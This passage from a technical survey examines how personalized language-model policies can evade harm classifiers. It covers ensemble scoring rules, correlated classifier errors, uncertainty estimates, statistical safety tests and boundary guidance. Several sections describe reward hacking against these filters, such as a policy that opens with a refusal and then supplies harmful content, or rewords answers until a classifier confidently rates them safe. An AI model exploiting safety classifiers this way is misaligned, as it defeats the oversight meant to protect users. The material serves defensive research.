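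## Ensembles of harm classifiers

When a policy exploits the errors of one harm classifier, a second classifier with different errors may still catch the harmful responses. To build an ensemble, developers train several classifiers separately, combine their scores $\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_J$ into one, and use the combined score in place of $\hat c$ in the harm constraint. Most experiments with ensembles have combined reward models, so their results must be adapted somewhat before they apply to harm classifiers.

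### Combining the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) compares three ways of combining reward models. The first takes the mean of the members' rewards. The second takes the lowest (worst-case) reward from any member, which protects against exploitation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the response. The third subtracts a multiple of the members' variance from the mean, so a response gets a lower reward when the members' rewards vary more.

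For a harm score, caution runs in the opposite direction. The dangerous error in a reward is a score that is too high, but in a harm score it is one that is too low. A cautious harm score therefore takes the maximum, or adds the spread to the mean:

| Rule | Reward | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r$ | $\bar c$ |
| Worst case | $\min_i r_i$ | $\max_i \hat c_i$ |
| Mean adjusted by spread | $\bar r - \kappa s$ | $\bar c + \kappa s$ |

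Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Suppose three classifiers score a harmful response at −2, −1 and +3, and the filter blocks any response whose combined score is above zero. The mean is 0, so the response passes. The maximum is +3 and the mean plus one standard deviation is about 2.2, so either rule blocks it. The minimum would be the cautious choice for a reward, but here it is −2, so the response passes.

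The maximum passes a response only if every member passes it, so the ensemble's blind spot is the overlap of the members' blind spots. The minimum passes a response if any member does, so its blind spot is the union of theirs. The mean falls between the two. Adding $\kappa$ standard deviations to the mean can block a response that every member passes. For example, scores of −1 and −5 have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, so $\kappa = 2$ gives a combined score of +1.

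### Why the members need a common zero

Scores from models trained only on pairwise comparisons have no fixed zero. Suppose one model scores two responses at 1 and 3, and another scores them at −9 and −7. Both models rate the second response 2 points higher, but taking the maximum always gives the first model's score, and taking the minimum always gives the second's. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that this makes the median and minimum meaningless. The paper solves the problem for rewards by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

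Making the scores in each pair sum to zero would not suit a harm classifier, because the milder of two unsafe responses would get a negative score and look safe. The safety labels in the Safe RLHF loss set a better zero point, and classifiers trained on the same definition of "unsafe" place it at roughly the same boundary.

Ensemble members can share a zero point but still score on different scales. If one member's scores run from −1 to 1 and another's from −10 to 10, the second dominates the mean. A filter that uses the maximum is unaffected, because it depends only on whether any score is above zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026) rescale each member with separate calibration data in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, but they warn that one overall correction doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

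### Experiments with reward ensembles

In an early test of ensembles, Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models that were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selection by the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

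Eisenstein and colleagues ran a larger study and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to choose the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time.

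Ensembles of five reward models worked better when their members differed in pretraining. On summaries of Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues selected the candidate with the highest mean score from their largest models, and a still larger reward model compared it with the original policy's output. The selected summary won 90% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single model. The aggregation rule made little difference, although taking the minimum score did worse overall.

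Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited flaws that every ensemble member shared. A policy optimized for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length, while those optimized for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble reveals uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but understates it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Harm classifiers in an ensemble may likewise all misjudge text unlike any that was labelled.

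Ensemble members can fail together even when they come from different model families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic word problems, using the average judgement of four models, each from a different family, as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Afrin and Shihab compared the plain mean with five other rules for choosing among 32 solutions to such problems. Ensembles overstated quality less than single judges and chose slightly better solutions, but no rule clearly beat the mean. Their test could detect only large differences, because the model that wrote the solutions got 3% of them right.

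### What the theorem on ensembling assumes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. They assume that the models are independent draws from one training procedure, that all rewards are bounded, and that the expected score of every response equals its true reward. As the number of models $n$ grows, the true reward of a policy optimized for their average approaches that of a policy optimized for the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many models.

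The assumption about expected scores is the demanding one. Write each member's error as

$$e_i = b + u_i$$

where $b$ is the error common to every model that the procedure produces and $u_i$ is specific to member $i$. Averaging removes $u_i$ but not $b$, and the theorem assumes that $b$ is zero for every response. If annotators never labelled dangerous instructions in the form of a film script, a thousand classifiers trained on their labels could all have the same blind spot. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

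Afrin and Shihab describe what happens when errors are correlated. If all members' errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a positive correlation, adding members cannot reduce this below $\rho\sigma^2$. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal their shared error. If every member underestimates a response's harm by the same amount, their disagreement doesn't change, so the rule $\bar c + \kappa s$ offers no extra protection against that error. Finding the shared error requires outside labels or stronger assumptions. One alternative is to estimate uncertainty from something other than disagreement.

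Measured correlations between judges' errors are high enough to limit the benefit of adding more judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences, they were worth only 2.9. At the correlation this implies, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was worth about two independent ones.

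### How often two classifiers miss the same harm

In tests by Lee and colleagues, Jev and Llama-Guard-3 each missed 11% of the 267 harmful responses. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same 1.2% of responses ($0.11^2$), but they both missed 15, or 5.6%. Taking the maximum of their outputs would therefore halve the miss rate, whereas it would cut the rate ninefold if the misses were independent.

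Wrong labels may account for part of the overlap, because a safe response mislabelled "harmful" counts as a miss for every classifier that correctly judges it safe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes most of its classifier's apparent misses to labelling errors, and correcting them lowered the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that new annotators disagreed with 27.5% of the prompt labels in WildGuardMix, the collection that includes the 267 responses. If 10 of the 15 shared misses were labelling errors, the remaining 5 would still be more than three times the roughly 1.5 expected if the classifiers erred independently.

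These rates describe a fixed set of responses, and optimization changes which responses a policy gives. A filter that uses the maximum blocks everything that either classifier catches, so all the harm that remains lies in the overlap, and a personal reward can then make it more common. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are harmful, that the filter never blocks a safe response, and that one user's reward is 4 points higher for every harmful response than for a safe one. With $\beta = 0.5$, optimization multiplies the odds of the remaining harmful responses by $e^8$, or about 3,000:

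| Filter | Harmful responses it misses | Harmful share of output before optimization | Harmful share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 11.2% | 0.11% | 77% |
| Two, with the measured overlap | 5.6% | 0.06% | 63% |
| Two, if independent | 1.2% | 0.01% | 27% |

Halving the miss rate reduces harm after optimization by less than a fifth, so the average miss rate greatly understates the risk for this user. For a user whose tastes lead only to harm that one of the classifiers catches, the same ensemble removes the problem entirely. An ensemble could therefore protect most users well but leave a few almost unprotected.

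The overlap can also change during training. Lee and colleagues collected responses from their training runs that a reference judge rated harmful but Jev had missed. GPT-4o-mini caught between 23% and 65% of them, depending on the run.

### Which differences between members help

With many personal rewards, the useful differences are those that relate to users' tastes. The error of the mean score is the mean of the members' errors, so the vector $g$, which holds the covariance of each personal feature with the classifier's error, also averages:

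$$g_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{J} g_i$$

Take thoroughness and brevity as the features again. If one classifier has $g = (0.2, -0.2)$ and another has $(-0.2, 0.2)$, the average is zero and, for weak optimization, no user's taste adds hidden harm. If the second has $(0.2, 0.2)$ instead, the average is $(0.2, 0)$. The two classifiers still differ, but they have the same value for thoroughness, so the ensemble doesn't help a user who wants thorough answers. Without measurements of these vectors, the case for any particular kind of difference rests on indirect evidence.

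Using different base models helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found little benefit from varying the provider alone. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a panel of judges based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.1, and its majority vote was slightly more accurate than the three-judge panel's (71% against 68%). A weaker classifier can therefore be useful in an ensemble if it makes different mistakes.

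The source of the labels may matter more than the model. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the training data of several safety classifiers and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix were labeled "unharmful", so a classifier could learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety. Every classifier trained on the examined datasets was sensitive to such phrases, which had an effect at least 10 percentage points larger than control text did. For classifiers based on Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe responses, the difference was at most 1.4 points. This shortcut could explain why a policy trained against WildGuard learned to open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content. Adding a classifier based on Aegis2 might have caught such responses, but adding another one trained on WildGuardMix probably would not have.

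Annotators from different groups notice different harms. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, each annotator gave the highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found systematic differences between demographic groups that a majority label would hide. Training one classifier per group would preserve these differences. If a response harms 2 in 100 readers, a classifier trained on pooled labels scores it at about −3.9, but one trained only on labels from the harmed readers could score it above zero. Taking the maximum of the classifiers' scores would then block the response for everyone, including the 98 readers it doesn't harm. That may be the right policy, but it gives the most easily harmed group a veto as well as correcting errors.

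Members can also specialize in different categories of harm. According to *Safety-Flag* (2026), ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50% of harmful items in a broad test, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. An ensemble of specialists needs to use the maximum score, because averaging would dilute a high score from a single specialist. If nine classifiers score a response at −2 and one specialist scores it at +5, the mean is −1.3 and the response passes.

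The most direct way to vary the classifiers for this problem is to train each on responses written for different users. Developers could train one on responses for people who like thorough answers, another on responses for people who like fiction, and so on. Each personal policy would then be checked by at least one classifier trained on similar text. Classifiers saved from successive rounds of retraining would form a similar ensemble. These designs are untested for harm classification, and the average correlation between the classifiers' errors would be an incomplete guide to their quality. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

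### Costs and cheaper substitutes

Running several classifiers takes longer than running one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four reward models took about four times as long as a single model. Weight averaging takes less computation because it combines the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one. Fu and Xue use a variant that copies parts of one model into eight "experts", trains them together and merges them. The merged model ran as fast as an ordinary one. With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, it generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles or plain weight averaging, although its gold score also declined after a peak. In direct comparisons of the resulting policies' answers, the best version won 22% of the time against the mean ensemble, lost 18% and tied the rest.

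A merged model is less suitable for a harm constraint because it produces only one score, so there is no maximum or spread to calculate. The models merged into it also share a starting point, so they lack the differences in pretraining that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) keeps separate scores by attaching three small output layers to one shared network. Taking the minimum of the three rewards worked about as well as a full ensemble of three models. A harm classifier built this way could take the maximum of its three scores, but text that the shared network represents badly would probably make all three scores wrong.

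More computing power cannot remove the extra false alarms caused by taking the maximum, which flags a safe response whenever any member does. On the benchmark *TRACE* (2026), the classifier with the best balance of errors missed 10.6% of harmful responses and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. If false alarms were independent, two classifiers with that false alarm rate would flag 27% of safe responses, and five would flag 55%. Five classifiers with HaloGuard's rate of 4.3% would flag about 20%. These totals would be lower if the false alarms overlapped. An ensemble works worst when its members share their misses but not their false alarms, because each new member then blocks more safe responses and catches little additional harm.

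Taking the maximum also raises scores for harmless and harmful responses alike. With five members and independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages about 1.2 points above the true harm. A limit $\tau$ chosen for one classifier is then too strict for the ensemble, and developers who loosen it lose some of the protection. A single classifier also catches more harm under a stricter limit, so a fair test would compare it with the ensemble at the same false alarm rate.

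## Harm estimates that account for uncertainty

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal errors that all its members share. Other methods estimate the uncertainty of a harm score in other ways, such as from how much similar text annotators have labelled, and then constrain the policy with a more cautious score. Whether this protects against harms the classifier misses depends on the kind of uncertainty they measure.

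### Three sources of uncertainty

A harm score can be unreliable because annotators have labelled few similar texts. Machine-learning researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. A score can also be unreliable because annotators disagree about the text, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. More labels give a better estimate of the disagreement but don't remove it. Sampling error affects averages, so a developer who tests a policy on 200 responses knows its average harm score only roughly.

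| Source | Common measures | When the measure can reveal a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Ensemble spread, distance from the training data | When the harmful text looks unfamiliar to the classifier |
| Disagreement among annotators | Predicted variance or range of their labels | When annotators were split over similar text |
| Finite test sample | Confidence interval for an average | Only when the test uses independent harm labels |

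Disagreement among annotators is a poor guide to harm that affects few readers. If 2 in 100 annotators label a response harmful, the labels (0 or 1) have a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the response looks almost undisputed.

Some methods separate uncertainty due to annotator disagreement from uncertainty due to unfamiliar text. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests its estimates of both by flipping training labels and by scoring unfamiliar text, on which its model was less certain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the two estimates and assumes that a reward's error is no larger than some function of them. This assumption fails when the model has a blind spot for text similar to examples that it has seen often and that annotators agreed about.

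Confident errors of this kind do occur. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that give upper and lower bounds, counts a prediction as "confident false" when the bounds for two responses don't overlap but the model ranks them wrongly. Model size and the starting checkpoint affected the results most. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the errors that safety classifiers make with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in its tests, but their confidence was less reliable. Adding a second model to predict the classifier's errors does not solve the problem. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best such model's confidence was off by about 20 percentage points on average across 13 unfamiliar datasets.

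### Constraining an upper estimate

The basic remedy replaces $\hat c$ in the harm constraint with an upper estimate:

$$\hat c(x,y) + k\,U(x,y) \le 0$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty of the score and $k$ sets how cautious the estimate is. If true harm never exceeds the upper estimate, every response that passes is safe.

In the earlier three-response example, the classifier gives both the ordinary response A and the harmful response C a score of −2. Suppose $U$ is 0.3 for A and 1.5 for C. With $k = 2$, the upper estimates are −1.4 and +1, so a filter blocks C and passes A. But if $U$ is also 0.3 for C, no value of $k$ separates the two.

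The same condition applies to users' tastes. The error of the upper estimate is $e - kU$, so its covariance with a personal reward is $\text{Cov}(r_u, e) - k\,\text{Cov}(r_u, U)$. The correction helps users whose tastes lead to responses with uncertain harm estimates, but gives no such help when a user's tastes lead to harmful responses that look familiar and so have low uncertainty.

One cheap measure of $U$ comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They use the last layer of a reward model, which represents each prompt and response as a vector $z$:

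$$U = b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}, \qquad M = aI + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$$

The sum runs over the training data, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. For example, suppose $a = 1$ and all 99 training vectors have length 1 and point in the same direction. A new vector of length 1 then has an uncertainty of $0.1b$ if it points in that direction and $b$ if it is perpendicular.

This formula measures how much similar text the training data contain, not whether the labels on that text are right for the new response. A film script with dangerous instructions gets a low $U$ if the data include many harmless scripts and the last layer represents it in much the same way as those.

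Using the upper estimate for every response can also be stricter than a limit on average harm requires. It assumes that the classifier underestimates the harm of every response as badly as possible at once, although an error in the weights that makes it underestimate one response may make it overestimate another. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for a single set of plausible last-layer weights that gives the whole policy its lowest average reward, and prove that this is less pessimistic. For harm, one would search for the weights that give the highest average. A filter on individual responses still needs the stricter version, because overestimating the harm of one response doesn't make up for letting a harmful one through.

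### A distribution of harm scores

Instead of a single number, a classifier can give a probability distribution over how harmful a response is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the score that a policy should optimize when the reward has such a distribution. They imagine an adversary who shifts the distribution towards low rewards but pays a KL cost, weighted by $\beta$, for doing so. The effective reward is then

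$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Treating harm as a negative reward, $r = -c$, gives the version for a harm constraint:

$$\tilde c = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{c/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest plausible values of harm. $\tilde c$ approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, so the two simplest ensemble rules are extreme cases of one formula. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$.

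If an ensemble's three members score a response at −2, −1 and +3, the response's effective harm is 0.24 with $\beta = 10$, 1.9 with $\beta = 1$ and 2.9 with $\beta = 0.1$. The normal formula is unreliable for so few scores. Their sample variance is 7, so with $\beta = 1$ the formula gives 3.5, which is higher than any member's score. Even with five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%, as Hahami and colleagues note.

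The same paper also derives the opposite effect for a policy that averages over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian way, with no adversary. Uncertainty then raises the effective reward, which would mean a lower score for harm. Caution is therefore a design choice and does not follow from uncertainty alone.

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, but say that the two can differ. This matters when each user has a separate multiplier, because harm then enters the user's objective as $\lambda_u c$ and the estimate in the normal case becomes $\mu + \lambda_u\sigma^2/2\beta$. Users whose preferences conflict more with the harm limit would then get a more cautious score. A fixed coefficient on $\sigma^2$ would keep the harm score the same for everyone. The paper is purely theoretical, so neither coefficient has been tested experimentally.

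### Conformal intervals and down-weighting

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to find how wide an interval must be to contain the true value with a chosen frequency. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a series of quantiles, which divide the range of plausible rewards into equally probable segments. For each held-out response, they count how many neighbouring segments it takes to cover the true reward, starting from the narrowest. They then build the interval for each new response from the number of segments that was enough for 90% of the held-out responses. A wide interval means the score is uncertain.

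During training with GRPO, they multiply a response's influence by

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2$ is the estimated variance of true quality within the group of responses to a prompt and $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise variance implied by the interval. If the signal variance is 4, a response with noise variance 1 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with noise variance 36 keeps 10%.

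In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A long, repetitive answer scores 20, a good short one scores 8, and the group average is 9. Down-weighting the long answer removes most of its influence, but the short answer still counts as slightly below average under the paper's formula because the average includes the uncertain 20.

Down-weighting uncertain harm scores could weaken a harm constraint. If the personal reward kept its full weight, it would dominate on the responses that the classifier scores least reliably. It would be safer to down-weight the combined score, so that the policy learns little from those responses, or to use the upper end of the interval as the harm score.

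The 90% coverage guarantee holds for new responses from the same distribution as the held-out data, and optimization changes that distribution. Intervals that fail on only 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses could fail on most of a personal policy's responses if the user's reward favours the ones where they fail as strongly as it favoured response C. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make their intervals unreliable.

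Their experiments measured only how well the method predicts existing labels. In one, which used harm-severity labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, the method's mean squared error was 0.013 on the half of the test responses it was most certain about, compared with 0.042 for the best alternative. This shows that the intervals can identify easy cases in ordinary data, but they have not yet been tested on a policy that optimizes against them.

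### Worst cases among correlated scores

It is also possible to limit harm without estimating where the classifier is uncertain. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the learned reward and the true reward have a known correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy. They then train the policy for the worst true reward that this correlation allows. Reversing the sign of their result gives an upper bound on the change in true harm:

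$$\Delta c \;\le\; \rho\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the change in measured harm and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Each kind of harm is in units of its own standard deviation under the reference policy.

For example, suppose the classifier underestimates harm by 5 points on 1 response in 1,000 and is exact on the rest. If its scores have a standard deviation of 2 and are independent of the error, the correlation between scores and true harm is 0.997. If optimization then raises the share of underestimated responses to 76% without changing measured harm, true harm rises by 3.8 points, the maximum under the bound. Keeping the rise below half a point would require a chi-squared divergence of at most 10, which would limit the share to about 10%.

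The bound doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so it also covers harmful responses that the classifier confidently rates as harmless. However, it is conservative about every large departure from the reference policy, including harmless ones, and it doesn't cover responses that the reference policy never gives. Developers must also know $\rho$, which requires independent harm labels. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values of $\rho$ and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

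The method was tested in five environments. In one of them, a reward model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward and a model with 8 billion provided the true reward. The method achieved better worst-case rewards than the chi-squared method of *Correlated Proxies* and, in the language-model test, than an ensemble. This advantage is unsurprising because the method optimizes worst-case reward. Its true rewards were competitive with those of the other methods.

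A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes the worst case less extreme. It lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features that were missing in training. In a personalized system, developers could apply the same idea to the shared features $\phi$ and guard only against errors that depend on the same features as users' tastes. This would not protect against errors that those features don't describe.

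Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume instead that for every pair of responses, the probability of each preference label is wrong by at most a small fixed amount. A blind spot violates this assumption because its errors are rare but large.

Most research on methods that account for uncertainty concerns rewards rather than harm constraints. For example, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes a method that keeps a policy closer to its starting point where the reward is uncertain. In a toy problem with three options, the method cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. The analysis assumes that reward errors average zero and are independent across responses, so it excludes systematic blind spots.

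Two exceptions work with harm scores directly. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of scores, aiming for a policy that exceeds any given harm level no more often than a reference does. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model whose caution about its worst responses can be adjusted after training. Both address the spread of scores across responses, not uncertainty about a single score. They can prevent a good average from masking a few openly harmful responses, but a response in the classifier's blind spot gets a low score, so both methods treat it as safe.

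### Pessimistic training and a safety test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, developed HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical guarantee to Safe RLHF. They first split the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the policy must satisfy a deliberately pessimistic limit:

$$\text{mean}(\hat c) + K \cdot \text{sd}(\hat c) \le \tau$$

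The factor $K$ depends on the required confidence and the sample sizes. It is enlarged because training checks the limit many times, which makes it easy to be overconfident about passing the final test.

The trained policy then answers the test prompts, and the developers calculate an upper confidence bound on its average harm score:

$$\text{mean}(\hat c) + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\text{sd}(\hat c)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

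where $m$ is now the number of test responses and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If this bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the policy. The probability of returning a policy whose average score is really over the limit is then at most $\delta$. This assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

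The guarantee covers the average of the learned score $\hat c$, so it bounds sampling error but not classifier error. With 4,000 test responses, a standard deviation of 4 and $\delta = 0.1$, the safety margin is only 0.08 points. A larger sample shrinks the margin further but doesn't reduce the classifier's error in a blind spot. In the three-response example, a policy that gives the harmful response C 76% of the time still passes, with a safety margin of zero because every answer scores −2.

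HC-RLHF also leaves out the two terms of the Safe RLHF loss that set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero. An average harm score below zero is therefore weak evidence that responses are safe, even if the harm model has no blind spot.

In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. GPT-4's comparison of answers to 100 unseen prompts is more relevant because it didn't use the cost model. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%. Pessimistic training may thus reduce harm somewhat, even though the guarantee doesn't cover that reduction. *MultiRisk* (2025) statistically controls several risks at once, but its two harm constraints also use a classifier's scores.

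A test can cover classifier error if it includes independent labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and allows for them in the test. The basic correction is

$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose a classifier flags 2.9% of a policy's responses, has a false alarm rate of 2% and catches 89% of harmful responses. The estimated harm rate is then about 1%. If the classifier catches only 30% of the harmful responses this policy produces, the same flag rate would mean a harm rate of 3.2%. Developers would therefore need to measure the catch rate on each personal policy's own responses.

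Human errors complicate the correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if we treat imperfect human labels as the truth, we measure only how well a judge agrees with the annotator. Its method adjusts for known human error rates but assumes that the judge and annotator err independently. That assumption would fail if people and the classifier misread the same kinds of responses.

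### Testing many personal policies

A test with a 5% error level passes an unsafe policy up to 5% of the time. If 1,000 personal policies are all slightly over the limit, about 50 could pass. To keep the chance of even one such mistake at or below 5%, developers can divide the error level by the number of policies, which gives 0.005% for each.

The stricter threshold makes the statistical margin about 2.4 times as wide, but when the test uses classifier scores, developers can easily narrow the margin by generating and scoring more responses. All 1,000 tests would share the classifier's errors, however, so 1,000 policies that exploit the same error could all pass.

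Independent labels avoid this problem but are expensive. To establish that a policy's harm rate is below 1%, annotators must find no harmful responses in a sample of 299 at the 5% significance level, or in a sample of 986 at the 0.005% level. Testing 1,000 policies at the 0.005% level would require almost a million labels. Developers would also have to repeat the test whenever a policy changed.

Testing representative users would take less work. Under weak optimization with equal multipliers, hidden harm is linear in the weights $w_u$, so it is greatest for users with the most extreme tastes. If tastes vary along only a few directions, developers could test the policies for the most extreme weights and infer that the other policies have no more hidden harm. Under strong optimization, hidden harm is no longer linear in the weights, so developers would also need to test some users with less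 extreme tastes.

### Staying away from the decision boundary

Classifiers often make mistakes near the line between safe and unsafe, and a policy that learns only to pass a filter may settle just on the safe side of it. *Don't Walk the Line* addresses this with "boundary guidance". If $t$ is the classifier's probability that a response is unsafe, the policy's reward is

$$\text{helpfulness} + |t - 0.5|$$

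The second term rewards responses that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, because the filter can reliably tell which to pass and which to block. On jailbreak prompts, training raised the share of the smallest model's responses with $t$ below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 80% to 97%. With the filter in place, GPT-4.1 judged all four models less harmful after training than before, and none became significantly less helpful.

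Results were worse with weaker classifiers. When $|t - 0.5|$ was the only reward and ShieldGemma-2B supplied the score, harm fell, but average helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10. Another variant rewarded answers to unsafe prompts for being more clearly unsafe, so that the filter would catch them. Harm rose in three of the four models, partly because the filter still missed some of the more explicit answers.

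Boundary guidance cannot expose harmful responses that the classifier confidently scores as safe, because it treats distance from the boundary as a sign of reliability. A response with $t = 0.02$ gets a margin reward of 0.48 whether or not it is harmful. A harmful response with $t = 0.4$ gets only 0.1, so the policy can increase its reward by rewording the response until the classifier confidently scores it as safe. Sarah Ball and Andreas Haupt, who developed the method, acknowledge that it might produce more of the harms about which a classifier is confidently wrong. The danger is greater with personal rewards, because a user's tastes can determine which of the confidently safe responses the policy favors.

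### Unequal refusals

Caution can also be unfair to users whose requests resemble few labelled examples. Suppose the added term $kU$ equals $20/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples similar to a request and its answer. Two users ask for the same harmless thing in different dialects, and the classifier correctly scores both answers at −2. With 10,000 similar examples for the first dialect, the upper estimate is −1.8 and the answer passes. With 64 examples for the second, the upper estimate is +0.5 and the system refuses.

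The second user gets a refusal because annotators labelled little text like theirs. The same can happen to people with unusual interests or rare preferences, whom personalization is supposed to serve. Under HC-RLHF, someone whose policy fails the test might get the unpersonalized model instead. These studies did not compare refusal rates between groups of users, so the size of this effect in real systems is unknown.

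Targeted labelling addresses the cause, and collecting labels where uncertainty is high partly automates the targeting. In the example, 192 more labels for the second dialect would lower its upper estimate to −0.75. The new labels help most if the annotators understand the dialect, because otherwise the classifier may become confident in wrong estimates.

Calibrating by group only partly solves this problem. An interval with 90% coverage overall could cover 92% of cases for a group containing 95% of users and only 52% for the other 5%. Calibrating each group separately gives both 90% coverage, but the smaller group may then need wider intervals, which cause more refusals. Developers could instead lower $k$ for that group until its harmless requests pass as often as everyone else's, but more harmful responses might then pass too. Equal refusal rates and equal protection can therefore conflict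 until there are more labels.

Some of the uncertainty is unrelated to harm, and a better comparison could remove it. Zhang and colleagues compare the policy's responses with acceptable reference answers to the same prompts, so that only uncertainty about the difference between them counts. If an unfamiliar dialect affects both answers in the same way, its effect cancels. They did this to avoid excessive pessimism about rewards, but a harm constraint could use the same comparison, provided the reference answers are known to be safe.

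When a system is uncertain, it can also send the response to a stronger judge or a person instead of refusing, as the cascade built around Jev does with uncertain verdicts. This replaces an unjustified refusal with a delay and an extra cost, although users from unfamiliar groups would face that delay more often.

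## Refitting the shared classifier on personalized outputs

If a harm classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of response, a wider safety margin may not block that response, and a second classifier may share the error. Refitting can correct the error by training the classifier on new labels for the text that personal policies now produce, which the original training data may hardly cover.

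### The procedure

One round has six steps:

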